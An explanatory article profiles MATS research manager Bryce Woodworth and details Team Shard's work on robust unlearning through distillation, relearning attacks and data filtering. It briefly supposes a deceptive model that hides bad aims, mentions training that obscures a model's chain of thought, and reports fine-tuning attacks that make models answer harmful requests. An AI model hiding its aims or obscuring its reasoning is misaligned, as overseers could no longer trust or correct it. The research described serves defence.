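# Bryce Woodworth and the Team Shard research on robust unlearning and recontextualization

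## Who Bryce Woodworth is and what he contributed

Bryce Woodworth is a research manager at MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with established researchers as mentors. He has also co-authored papers from Team Shard, the MATS group that Alex Turner and Alex Cloud mentor. One paper introduces a method for robust unlearning, which removes a capability from a language model so that later training does not quickly restore it. Another introduces recontextualization, which changes a model's prompts during training so that a flawed reward teaches less misbehavior. Woodworth's documented part in the unlearning work is mostly organisational and editorial.

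MATS lists Woodworth as Research Management Regional Lead and says he emphasizes strategic clarity and building basic habits and skills. He previously worked as a software engineer and a productivity coach, and he has a master's degree in computer science and engineering from UC San Diego. He started local groups in San Diego and Mountain View for AI safety and for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money.

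He had published research well before the Team Shard papers. ML Anthology, a bibliographic index of machine-learning papers, lists him as first author of "Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics" (2018), with Francesco Ferrari, Teofilo Zosa and Laurel Riek. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm computes the preferences that would best explain a person's recorded actions. An assistive robot could use such a method to adapt its help to a particular user.

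### What a MATS research manager does

MATS, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, runs in cohorts. Its autumn 2026 programme lasted ten weeks, in Berkeley and London, with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants could also apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. For the summer 2027 cohort, MATS is offering a $19,200 stipend, computing resources worth $24,000, and housing. MATS calls its participants fellows, though they are referred to as scholars in older documents.

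Mentors supervise the research, but they have limited time. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, a fellow should expect at least one hour a week with a mentor, plus messages in between. Research managers provide much of the remaining support. They track progress and clear obstacles, and the job description in MATS's *Research Manager* also lists giving feedback on papers, joining a research team in a supporting role, and making sure a project has a workable plan.

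*About my Job*, by a manager who worked in the London office in 2025, describes the role in more detail. Each scholar got a weekly meeting of about half an hour and roughly another hour of follow-up. At the meetings they talked through results, planned the next experiments, set goals and worked out what to ask the mentor. The manager used the follow-up time to read drafts, help with job and grant applications, and sort out reimbursements or access to computers. The manager found that deep technical understanding of a project was often unnecessary, because scholars could make progress just by explaining their priorities and uncertainties to someone else. Pushing back was harder, but too much encouragement early on could leave a scholar running experiments without learning anything from them.

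The job varies a good deal from manager to manager. Some review code, others concentrate on coaching, and one, in the post *What I like about MATS and research management*, prefers the title "research coach". Senior managers also supervise other managers. Woodworth's title suggests that he does too, although MATS does not list his duties in that detail.

### His argument for coaching

Woodworth explained his interest in this kind of work in 2022, after he had left software engineering to spend about a year learning to coach. On 13 April of that year, he opened a page for short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he argued that many effective altruists will accomplish much less than they could and that there are cost-effective ways to narrow the gap. He thought the first claim was nearly self-evident and focused on the second.

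He argued partly from experience. He felt he got far more out of regular "pair debugging", where two people work on one person's problem together, than he put into it. Many people he knew wanted such sessions but were not getting them. He had also heard for years that effective altruist causes were short of talent, but most discussion he saw was about recruiting talented people or urging existing members to try bigger projects. Helping existing members get better at their work seemed neglected to him.

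He then tried a rough calculation. Suppose three skilled coaches spend two years training twelve people who are early in their careers:

- (3 coaches + 12 participants) × 2 years = 30 person-years
- 30 person-years ÷ 12 participants = 2.5 person-years per participant
- 2.5 years ÷ a 40-year career = 6.25%

On these figures the programme breaks even if it raises each participant's lifetime impact by 6.25 percent, which Woodworth gave as "<7%". If the two years of training come out of the forty, the gain has to come from the remaining thirty-eight and the threshold is 6.6 percent, still within his bound. Because only the average matters, one participant becoming 75 percent more effective would be enough for the programme to break even, even if the other eleven gained nothing.

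The calculation counts everyone's time equally. Good coaches may have better uses for theirs, but the effect is limited because participants' time makes up 24 of the 30 person-years. If a coach's year were worth four of a participant's, the threshold would rise to 10 percent. The threshold would fall if participants did useful work during the two years, since Woodworth didn't count any such work.

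How long the benefit lasts matters more. His figure assumes it lasts a whole career. If people drop the habit after ten years, it would have to make them 25 percent more effective during those years to cover the same cost, which is a much stronger claim about coaching.

Selection is the most serious difficulty because it makes it hard to tell whether a programme has cleared the bar. The 6.25 percent has to be a gain over what the same people would have achieved without the coaching. An intensive programme attracts ambitious applicants and picks the best of them, so its graduates will probably outperform their peers even if the training does nothing. MATS, for example, reports that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but it chose them through a competitive admissions process, and many might have entered the field anyway. A fair test would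 need a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed admission.

So the arithmetic is a better reason to try such a programme than to expect it to work. Woodworth claimed little more than that, calling the estimate naive and offering it as an aid to intuition. He wrote that he had chosen coaching mainly because he enjoyed it, and that this was a warning sign of motivated reasoning. His open questions included whether the gap in impact was as large as he thought, whether training could close it, which kinds of help worked best, and how he could tell if he was suited to giving it.

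He himself raised the objection that if the opportunity were so good, existing organisations would already have taken it. He answered that *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's book about when institutions leave worthwhile things undone, had convinced him not to let this stop him from acting on his own judgement. That is a reason to investigate, but other organisations may still have looked at coaching and found the returns poor.

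Later evidence fits only part of Woodworth's argument, which assumes that talent is scarce. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, and concluded that the field lacks senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. MATS has a stake in the subject, since it trains people for these organisations. Its finding suggests that skill is scarce, but that the worst shortage is at a level early-career people take years to reach. A programme that produces more capable juniors could therefore leave more people waiting for supervision. Research management may ease the shortage by taking over planning and logistics, which would give mentors more time for research.

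In a separate forum comment, Woodworth disputed the idea that people differ little in their automatic, unconscious thinking. His impression was that most of the skill differences he noticed between himself and others came from intuition and pattern-matching, and much less from explicit reasoning. This is consistent with his later emphasis on habits at MATS.

These views are all about developing talent. Woodworth appears to have published no extended statement of his own on technical AI safety or AI policy, and the technical positions in the Team Shard papers belong to their authors jointly.

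### Team Shard

The group takes its name from shard theory, which Turner helped formulate. According to the theory, a person's values grow out of many separate drives, or "shards", each strengthened by past rewards in particular situations. But most of the group's published work is experimental. It helped develop steering vectors, which change a language model's behavior by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity while it runs. It also developed gradient routing, which confines what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network.

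Turner says that he meets with each scholar for about 45 minutes a week, that the team has a weekly lunch, and that scholars occasionally meet with Cloud. Cloud was a scholar in the group in summer 2024 and became co-mentor with the next cohort, MATS 7.0. The unlearning paper came out of that cohort, and the recontextualization work came out of the summer 2025 cohort, MATS 8.0.

The mentors' affiliations have changed since some of this work appeared. MATS's current description of the group, *Team Shard*, lists Cloud as a member of technical staff at Anthropic and Turner as an independent researcher. Turner resigned from Google DeepMind after Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful government purpose, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, written under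 his pen name, TurnTrout, he objected that the deal contained no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

### Some machine-learning terms

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and picks up both useful and dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller dataset. It can add a skill, change the model's manner or discourage certain answers, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it.

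Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns to give each possible next word a probability similar to the teacher's, without copying the teacher's weights. Developers commonly use distillation to make smaller models that cost less to run.

A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers, including any instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scoring procedure may be another model, and it may reward the wrong thing.

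### His part in the papers

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes what each of its nine authors did and is the clearest record of Woodworth's contribution. As research manager, he organised and ran the team's research meetings, coordinated logistics and helped the members keep in touch. He also did some of the copy-editing and gave feedback on presentation and clarity. These tasks closely match MATS's general description of a research manager's job.

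Other people did the experiments. Bruce Lee ran most of them and drew the figures. Addie Foote ran the experiments on WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge, after Harish Kamath built the first working version of them. Jacob Goldman-Wetzler was the first to show that the central idea worked. Alex Infanger did much to define the problem and write the paper, and Leni Shor explored why the method might work. Cloud suggested combining distillation with unlearning, and Turner proposed an earlier form of the approach during the gradient routing research. Cloud and Turner led the team together.

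Lee and colleagues also credit all the authors, including Woodworth, with contributing to the early development of the paper's ideas, so his role was not only administrative. That credit is general, though, and in the individual entries they trace the main ideas to Cloud, Turner and Goldman-Wetzler. The six authors listed before Woodworth are labeled "core contributors", but he is not.

Less is publicly known about Woodworth's part in the recontextualization work. He is fourth of the nine authors on the paper. According to the team's post on the method, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming*, the work was done in Team Shard's MATS 8.0 cohort under Turner and Cloud. He may well have played much the same role as in the unlearning project, but his position in the author list is not enough to establish that.

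He is also the third of five authors on "Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought", which ML Anthology lists under ICLR 2026. The paper is about how training on a model's final outputs can make its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing.

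## How to remove a capability so that it is hard to train back in

Developers usually try to remove a capability by fine-tuning a model until it no longer shows the capability, but a little more fine-tuning can bring it back. Lee and colleagues suppress the capability the same way, then train a new or badly damaged network to imitate the resulting model.

### The task

As Lee and colleagues define it, a robust unlearning method starts from four things:

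- a *reference model*, which has both the wanted and the unwanted capabilities
- a *retain set*, a collection of examples of the capabilities to keep
- a *forget set*, a collection of examples of the capabilities to remove
- a larger body of training data that nobody has labeled as wanted or unwanted

The method turns these into a new model, which should have high retain performance and low elicited forget performance. Retain performance is how well the model does at the things it was meant to keep. Elicited forget performance is how well it does at the things it was meant to forget, after someone has tried hard to bring them back. The team tried to bring them back with a relearning attack, which fine-tunes the model on the forget set. They repeated each attack at ten learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights) and counted the attacker's best result,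 because a single badly chosen learning rate could make a weak unlearning method look strong.

In privacy research, the aim of unlearning is usually to erase the influence of particular records, and the retain and forget sets together make up the model's whole training data. When the aim is to remove a capability, the sets are only samples that illustrate it, so nobody has to find every document the model learned it from.

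### The two test settings

The team trained small models from scratch, which let them control exactly what was in each model's training data. The models used scaled-down versions of the Gemma 2 architecture, from Google's family of language models of that name.

In the language setting, the team aimed to keep English and remove Korean. The reference model had 100 million weights and was trained on about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each language. The team measured its ability in each language by cross-entropy loss on text left out of its training data. This loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better prediction.

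In the arithmetic setting, the aim was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The reference model had 300 million weights and was trained on arithmetic mixed with ordinary English text. Some problems were bare equations, and others were short stories about things like sharing cookies. Addition and subtraction used whole numbers from 1 to 50, multiplication and division used numbers from 1 to 20, and every division left no remainder. The measure was the percentage of correct answers.

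These settings are good for finding out why unlearning fails, but they make it unusually easy to tell wanted from unwanted material. Korean text looks nothing like English text, whereas dangerous biology shares most of its vocabulary and concepts with ordinary biology.

### Why matching the right outputs is not enough

For each setting the team also trained an oracle model, which had the same architecture as the reference model but never saw the unwanted material. The language oracle trained only on English, and the arithmetic oracle got extra English text in place of multiplication and division.

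Many researchers treat such a model as the ideal result of unlearning. *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching* (Georgiev, Rinberg, Park et al., 2025) describes the goal as a model whose outputs are statistically indistinguishable from those of a model retrained without the forget set. Lee and colleagues tested whether reaching that goal would make unlearning robust. They had a real oracle, so they could train directly on its outputs, which a developer with an ordinary model could not do.

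The team used the oracle as the teacher for two students. One was the reference model, which already had the unwanted capability. The other had the same architecture but started from random weights. Both trained until their outputs almost perfectly matched the oracle's on wanted and unwanted material. The team then attacked the oracle and both students with 500 steps of fine-tuning on the forget set, or about 8 million tokens in the language setting and 2 million in arithmetic.

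The student that started as the reference model relearned the capability quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. This held in both settings and at every learning rate.

Even the oracle eventually reached 50 percent accuracy on multiplication and division under this attack, according to Lee and colleagues. Fine-tuning on the forget set teaches the capability as well as uncovering whatever remains of it, and no unlearning method can stop a model from learning something for the first time. The fair standard for a method is therefore the oracle's rate of relearning.

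The experiment separates a model's behavior from its latent capability, meaning what a little training can bring out of it. The two students behaved almost identically before the attack, but their different starting weights determined how fast they relearned. Imperfect matching is unlikely to explain why one student relearned quickly, because the randomly initialized student was not an exact match either and it relearned slowly.

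A toy network with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies its input *x* by *a* and then by *b*, and the unwanted capability is to output 5*x*. Two versions of the network both have *b* = 0, but *a* is 5 in one and 0.1 in the other. Both output zero for every input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. But gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes *b* in proportion to *a*. Its first step moves *b* fifty times as far in the network where *a* = 5, and there *b* only has to reach 1 for the capability to return in full. In that network, setting *b* to zero hid the capability but left *a* = 5 in place.

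Bruce Lee gives a similar account of real networks in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), a personal essay about the paper. A network learns weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many behaviors at once, rather than storing each capability separately. Most unlearning methods barely change those weights, so the easiest way for later fine-tuning to restore a capability is to reconnect what is still there. Lee points to experiments that support this view, but says there is no formal argument that it must be true.

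In the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Lee and colleagues conclude that training can drastically change a model's outputs while leaving its underlying capabilities intact. Near-perfect outputs therefore don't prove that a capability has been removed. The randomly initialized student had the right outputs and was also robust, which suggests training a randomly initialized model as a remedy. In practice there is no oracle for it to learn from, so the method has to create a substitute.

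### Step 1: suppress the capability

The substitute is the reference model after ordinary unlearning. It doesn't need to be robust, because its only job is to produce the right outputs for a student to copy. Lee and colleagues tried three existing methods, each of which trains the model to make a sum of two terms as small as possible:

- **Gradient Difference (GradDiff)** minimizes −L_forget + L_retain, where each L is the cross-entropy loss on that set. The minus sign makes training push the model towards worse predictions on the forget set.
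- **Maximizing Entropy (MaxEnt)** minimizes L_uniform + L_retain. L_uniform measures how far the model's predictions on the forget set are from giving every possible token the same probability.
- **Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU)** minimizes L_misdirect + L_preserve and works on the model's internal activity. On forget examples it pushes the activity in chosen layers towards a random direction. On retain examples it keeps the activity close to the original model's.

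The table gives the losses in the language setting across the eight learning rates the team tried for each method. A good result is a high Korean loss and an English loss that has hardly changed.

| Method | English loss (4.94 before) | Korean loss (3.47 before) |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 4.99 to 5.08 | 30.6 to 35.1 |
| MaxEnt | 4.94 to 4.99 | 11.3 to 12.4 |
| RMU | 5.46 to 9.85 | 7.3 to 11.3 |

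Gemma 2 chooses among roughly 256,000 tokens, so a model that gave each one the same probability would have a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.5. MaxEnt brought the loss close to that level and stopped, because its objective is fully met when all tokens are equally likely. GradDiff's objective has no such limit. It drove the loss to more than twice that level, so the model was giving the correct Korean token a far lower probability than chance would. RMU damaged the model's English the most.

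In arithmetic, ten training steps with the MaxEnt setting the team chose cut accuracy on multiplication and division, the operations to remove, from 86.75 percent to 1.25 percent. Accuracy on addition and subtraction, the operations to keep, fell from 87.5 percent to 79.5 percent. RMU did worse on both, with about 62 percent on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on multiplication and division. GradDiff was sensitive to the learning rate. It left accuracy on multiplication and division at 83.25 percent with a rate of 0.000007, but cut it to 1.5 percent with a rate of 0.000008. The team used MaxEnt for the later experiments in these two settings.

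The student learns from the suppressed model, so it has no direct way to recover the eight points that model lost on addition and subtraction.

### Step 2: start afresh, or damage the weights

The simplest choice is to discard the old weights. In the version called Unlearn-and-Distill, the student has the same architecture as the suppressed model but starts from random weights, so it has to learn everything again, which takes a lot of compute.

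UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, is the cheaper version. Its student is a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

- θ_suppressed is the full set of weights after step 1.
- θ_perturbed is the full set of weights after the damage, from which the student starts.
- α (alpha) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of each old weight to take away.
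- N is a set of random numbers, one for each weight. The team drew them by Xavier initialization, a common recipe for the starting weights of a new network.
- β (beta) is a positive number that scales the noise up or down.

Take a single weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. The new weight is

(1 − 0.6) × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.200 + 0.012 = 0.212

Most of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, and the noise adds only 0.012. The team's code does the same calculation for every weight in the network's weight matrices, but it shrinks the one-dimensional lists of parameters without adding noise.

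With α = 0 the model is unchanged. With α = 1 and β = 1 none of the old weights remain and the student is effectively newly initialized, which is the same as Unlearn-and-Distill. When the team varied both numbers in the language setting, changes in α affected robustness much more than changes in β, and values of β below 1 generally did as well as 1 or better. Shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. Lee and colleagues also tried spreading the damage over several rounds. They report that the repair was faster when they added the same total noise all at once, though they didn't test this thoroughly.

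Lee's essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, treats enough damage as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The amount needed probably depends on the model's size, how long it trained and which capability is the target. The essay also cites research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, but only if the two started from the same weights. This would help explain why a fresh student doesn't pick up the hidden capability. It also suggests a risk for UNDO, whose student still shares part of its weights with its teacher unless α is close to 1.

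### Step 3: repair the student by distillation

The suppressed model, undamaged, now serves as the teacher. At each position in a text, training reduces the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token:

D_KL(T ∥ S) = Σ T(v) × ln [T(v) / S(v)]

Here T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, S(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The result is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If there were only two tokens and the teacher gave them 0.8 and 0.2 while the student gave 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence would be 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. "Forward" means that the teacher's probabilities are the weights, so the penalty is largest when the student gives a low probability to a token that the teacher gives a high probability.

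Lee and colleagues distilled on the same kind of mixed data that the reference model had trained on, including Korean and multiplication. This data doesn't teach the student the capability they wanted to remove, because the student learns to match the teacher's predictions rather than the token that actually comes next in the text. After MaxEnt, the teacher's predictions for Korean are close to uniform, so the student learns to make equally uninformative ones. The data also needs no labels, because the teacher's predictions serve as the targets.

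Filtering the forbidden text out of the distillation data without changing the teacher is less reliable. Lee and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment with simple children's stories, and the student still did well on the forget data. A teacher's predictions can reveal more than the text does. Suppose a company has data centers in two cities and the location of one is secret. Given a harmless sentence about the other, the teacher may assign a high probability to both cities, and the student will learn both. Filtering did work in the language setting, where the contexts for English and Korean are very different.

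In the discussion under the team's post, one commenter doubted that this distinction matters for RMU. If RMU just makes the model produce noise when text looks harmful and behave normally otherwise, then distilling an RMU model is much like filtering the data with a classifier. A team member replied that small differences in predictions on harmless text are probably important, but the team had not tested this. The objection is reasonable, and it leaves open how much the suppression step adds over a good filter when the wanted and unwanted material are easy to tell apart.

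An UNDO student trains until it reaches 95 percent of the teacher's retain performance or has gone through the pretraining data once, whichever comes first. Because the target is relative to the teacher, a student whose teacher has 79.5 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction can stop at about 75.5 percent, well below the reference model's original 87.5 percent. In Unlearn-and-Distill, Lee and colleagues trained the student for as many steps as the corresponding pretrained model had received.

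### Step 4: try to train the capability back in

The last step is the relearning attack, which uses the same 500 steps and ten learning rates as the oracle experiment. The team checked each model every five steps and recorded the best result that any learning rate had produced by that point. They compared models with suppression alone, models with suppression followed by distillation, and the oracle.

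Unlearn-and-Distill substantially slowed relearning for all three suppression methods in both settings. In some cases the student relearned almost as slowly as the oracle. The result was weakest for RMU in arithmetic, where distillation still helped but the student relearned faster than the students of the other two methods. The RMU teacher had also kept the most ability to multiply and divide, and a student can copy any capability its teacher still shows.

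With UNDO, relearning became slower as α rose. An α of 0.2 noticeably slowed relearning in the language setting, but in arithmetic the improvement became meaningful only from about 0.55. An amount of damage that works for one capability may therefore do little for another.

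## What robust unlearning costs and where it fell short

UNDO's main setting is α, the share of each old weight that it removes before the repair. A higher α makes the unwanted capability harder to train back in, but the repair takes longer. This trade-off was favorable in small models, but with a larger pretrained model, the team could not run enough repair to use a high α.

### Choosing the amount of damage

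Lee and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off against perfect data filtering, which the oracle model represents:

- robustness score = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) ÷ (P_filtered − P_suppressed)
- compute ratio = S_UNDO ÷ S_filtered

P is a model's performance on the forget task after a relearning attack, and S is the number of training steps. A score of 0 means UNDO did no better than suppression alone, and a score of 1 means it did as well as perfect filtering. For example, if after the attack the suppressed model gets 80 percent of multiplication and division problems right, the oracle 50 percent and the UNDO model 59 percent, the score is (59 − 80) ÷ (50 − 80) = 0.7.

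The team tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, and higher values made unlearning more robust but required more compute. In the language setting, robustness grew roughly in line with compute, while in arithmetic the first increases in compute improved robustness the most. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the oracle with 60 to 80 percent of the compute, and the team needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

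A developer could decide which attack the model has to withstand, repair and attack copies with several values of α, and keep the lowest value whose copy withstands the attack. Every trial requires a repair run. Trials on a smaller model would take less compute but could give the wrong α, since the right value probably depends on the model's size.

The saving of 20 to 40 percent also depends on whether the developer already has a trained model. A developer who does can compare UNDO with retraining from scratch, as the team did. Without one, the developer would need a full training run followed by UNDO, whereas filtering needs only one run. The ratio is also based on steps, and a distillation step takes more computation than an ordinary one because the teacher has to process the text too. If the teacher is as large as the student, this adds about a third to the computation for the same amount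 of text, which would raise a ratio of 0.6 to 0.8 and a ratio of 0.8 to slightly above 1.

### Comparison with other unlearning methods

Lee and colleagues compared UNDO at α = 0.6 with three methods that try to make unlearning last in other ways:

- **Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM)** looks for weights where small changes barely affect the outputs, so that a little fine-tuning achieves less.
- **Representation Noising (RepNoise)** adds noise to the model's internal activity on forget material.
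- **UNDIAL** also uses distillation, but doesn't damage the weights first.

Before any attack, plain GradDiff and MaxEnt had a good balance of retained and forgotten abilities, but they lost it quickly once relearning began. SAM and RepNoise also deteriorated substantially under stronger attacks. UNDO kept the best balance after both 40 and 500 relearning steps, in language and in arithmetic. Its lead over UNDIAL fits the oracle experiment, in which distillation helped little when the student kept its old weights.

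The team tried many settings for each rival method to make the comparison fair, but distillation takes much more compute than unlearning by fine-tuning, so the compute budgets were far from equal. Lee and colleagues argue that the extra compute is justified only when robust removal is critical.

### Hazardous knowledge in a pretrained model

The team then moved to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, and to the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Its multiple-choice questions measure knowledge that could help with biological or cyber attacks.

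Even the suppression step was harder on this benchmark. With the benchmark's own text collections, methods other than RMU apparently distinguished forget text from retain text by incidental differences, and the forgetting did not carry over to the benchmark's questions. The team had another language model turn both collections into questions and answers, so the main difference between them was subject matter.

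The repair was the bigger problem. The team measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

| α | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 0.25. The α value that had worked well in the small models left this model with no measurable general knowledge, so the team used α = 0.25 instead.

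At that level, UNDO still slowed relearning in both biology and cyber, with either a MaxEnt or an RMU teacher. The team tried seven kinds of attack and judged each method by the attack that worked best against it. But UNDO had no clear advantage after accounting for the loss of general knowledge, as other methods reached similar combinations of forgetting and general knowledge. It was among the best methods for biology but only competitive for cyber.

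Lee and colleagues think they undertrained the model. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent of Gemma-2-2B's two trillion pretraining tokens. At α = 0.6, the small models had needed about 35 percent of their pretraining data in the language setting and 20 percent in arithmetic. The same fractions of Gemma's data would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what the team used. Their runs took about seven hours on one high-end GPU, so training at that scale would take roughly 9,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours, which is a lot for a small research group but not for a company that pretrains models. The team also lacked Gemma's original training data and used a substitute mixture.

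This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. One test would keep α at 0.6 and increase the distillation data in tenfold steps. If MMLU recovered while relearning stayed slow, undertraining would be the likely cause. If relearning sped up as MMLU recovered, the hazardous knowledge would probably be too entangled with ordinary knowledge for this method to separate them.

Suitable models already exist. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) released models with 6.9 billion parameters and their training data. One model was trained on all of the data, and others on versions filtered to remove text on hazardous biology. A team could apply UNDO to the unfiltered model, repair it on the original data and use a filtered model as the oracle.

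### When the teacher is poor

More repair would not make up for a teacher that had unlearned poorly. The clearest case is RMU on arithmetic, where no learning rate gave a good result. A lower rate than the one the team chose preserved 76 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction but left 23 percent on multiplication and division. A higher rate reduced multiplication and division to 3.5 percent but also lowered addition and subtraction to 52 percent. A student that imitates any of these teachers will be weak at addition and subtraction and will still learn some of the multiplication and division that unlearning was meant to remove.

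It therefore makes sense to test the teacher thoroughly before spending compute on distillation. For WMDP, the team shortlisted three suppressed models per method and used the one that had retained the most useful knowledge as the teacher. This protects general ability, but that model may also have retained more hazardous knowledge.

### Lee's "Bitter Lessons"

In his personal essay *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first author Bruce Lee draws a stronger conclusion than the paper does. For him, the main lesson is that robustly removing a capability after training may be impossible without a lot of compute. Existing low-compute methods fail, and he suspects that every future one will too. He thinks the compute required grows with how much of the network's structure has to change. He makes an exception for future models that are sparse and fully interpretable, and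 he accepts that low-compute suppression may be enough against weaker attackers.

Lee is more hopeful about distillation because companies often distill their models anyway, so unlearning first would add little to the cost. He also speculates that distillation could help with a deceptive model that behaves well while hiding bad aims, because a fresh student might learn only the good behavior. None of the paper's experiments test this idea, and it would fail if the teacher's outputs revealed the hidden aims anywhere in the distillation data.

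One reader replied that the findings resembled how people can suddenly remember things they seemed to have forgotten. The comparison fits suppression, but it is irrelevant to Lee's claim about cost.

The experiments support only part of that claim. The oracle experiment shows that producing the right outputs is not enough to make unlearning robust, and the UNDO results show that greater robustness takes more compute. Neither rules out a method that needs little compute because it changes the weights in some better way.

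Two later papers report progress on such methods. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a step called BECON to NPO, a common unlearning method, and tests it on a model with seven billion weights. Three passes of relearning raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 26 to 51 percent with NPO alone, but accuracy stayed at 26 percent, about the level of guessing, when BECON was added. When the attacker had 60 examples, accuracy reached 36 percent with BECON and 63 percent without it. BECON's protection thus weakened under an attack that used far less data than the eight million tokens Lee and colleagues used in the language setting.

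*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) targets minor components of a model's internal representations, and reports less relearning on two model architectures without a loss in MMLU performance. It also finds that SAM's benefits are inconsistent, which agrees with the UNDO comparison. To refute Lee, a low-compute method would have to produce a model that relearns as slowly under a strong attack as a filtered model does.

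### Keeping the capability out during pretraining

Lee's other suggestion is to plan for removal before training starts, most simply by filtering the data. O'Brien and colleagues first searched every document for suspicious terms, then had a small classifier check those that contained at least two. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the compute for training the model. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on hazardous biology, more than ten times what the post-training baselines withstood. They showed no visible loss of other abilities.

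Such cheap filtering weakens one argument for UNDO, that labeling a whole corpus costs too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls filtering a promising defense against tampering, but notes that mistakes and cost limit it and that it seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so mostly harmless pages could stay. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

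Gradient routing, which Team Shard developed, tolerates labeling errors better. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), including Jacob Goldman-Wetzler from the unlearning team, improved it in a method called SGTM. They reserved a small part of the network for biology, let text labeled as biology change only that part, and set the reserved weights to zero after training. They also used SGTM to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish. In that experiment, even unlabeled Spanish text tended to change mostly the reserved part, apparently because the network had already begun to store Spanish there. With up to 40 percent of the Spanish text unlabeled, the rest of the network learned no more than it would have from 2 percent of that unlabeled text. SGTM took about 5 or 6 percent more compute, and a developer has to choose the forbidden subject in advance.

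In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical text they had filtered out. For a model with about one billion weights, restoring the model's ability took an attacker 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

All three teams used RMU as a baseline, so it gives a rough common measure. The table shows how much fine-tuning data it took to restore the unwanted ability, as a multiple of the amount needed after RMU.

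| Research | Model size (weights) | Method | Multiple of RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Strict article filtering | 7 |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | SGTM | 7 |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Token removal | 13 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Document filtering with suppression | 14 |

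The rows can't be ranked against each other because the subjects and data differ, and because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered. The absolute numbers are also small. Their best model's resistance failed after 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01 percent of the amount used to pretrain it.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use information they hadn't learned if someone put it in the prompt. An additional safeguard helped, but no defense they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. UNDO would probably have the same weakness, since it too targets only what the weights contain.

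### Tests by outsiders

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers often report defenses resisting thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers break the best ones within several hundred. The benchmark, from FAR.AI and several universities, covers nine kinds of tampering and searches for the attacker's best settings. Tampering made all 21 models tested much more willing to answer harmful requests, and they kept most of their abilities. One defense, TAR, gave some protection but lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 0.45 to about 0.18. Lee and colleagues could not find settings for TAR that preserved enough of the model's other abilities.

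TamperBench's results come from models that refuse requests they could fulfill, so they provide little evidence about models whose knowledge has been removed. Hossain and colleagues note that their tools could test those models too. No outside team appears to have published such a test of UNDO or a replication of it. Rathi and Radford suggest distillation from an unlearned model for future research, and Glarou and Jaggi cite the UNDO paper without testing its method.

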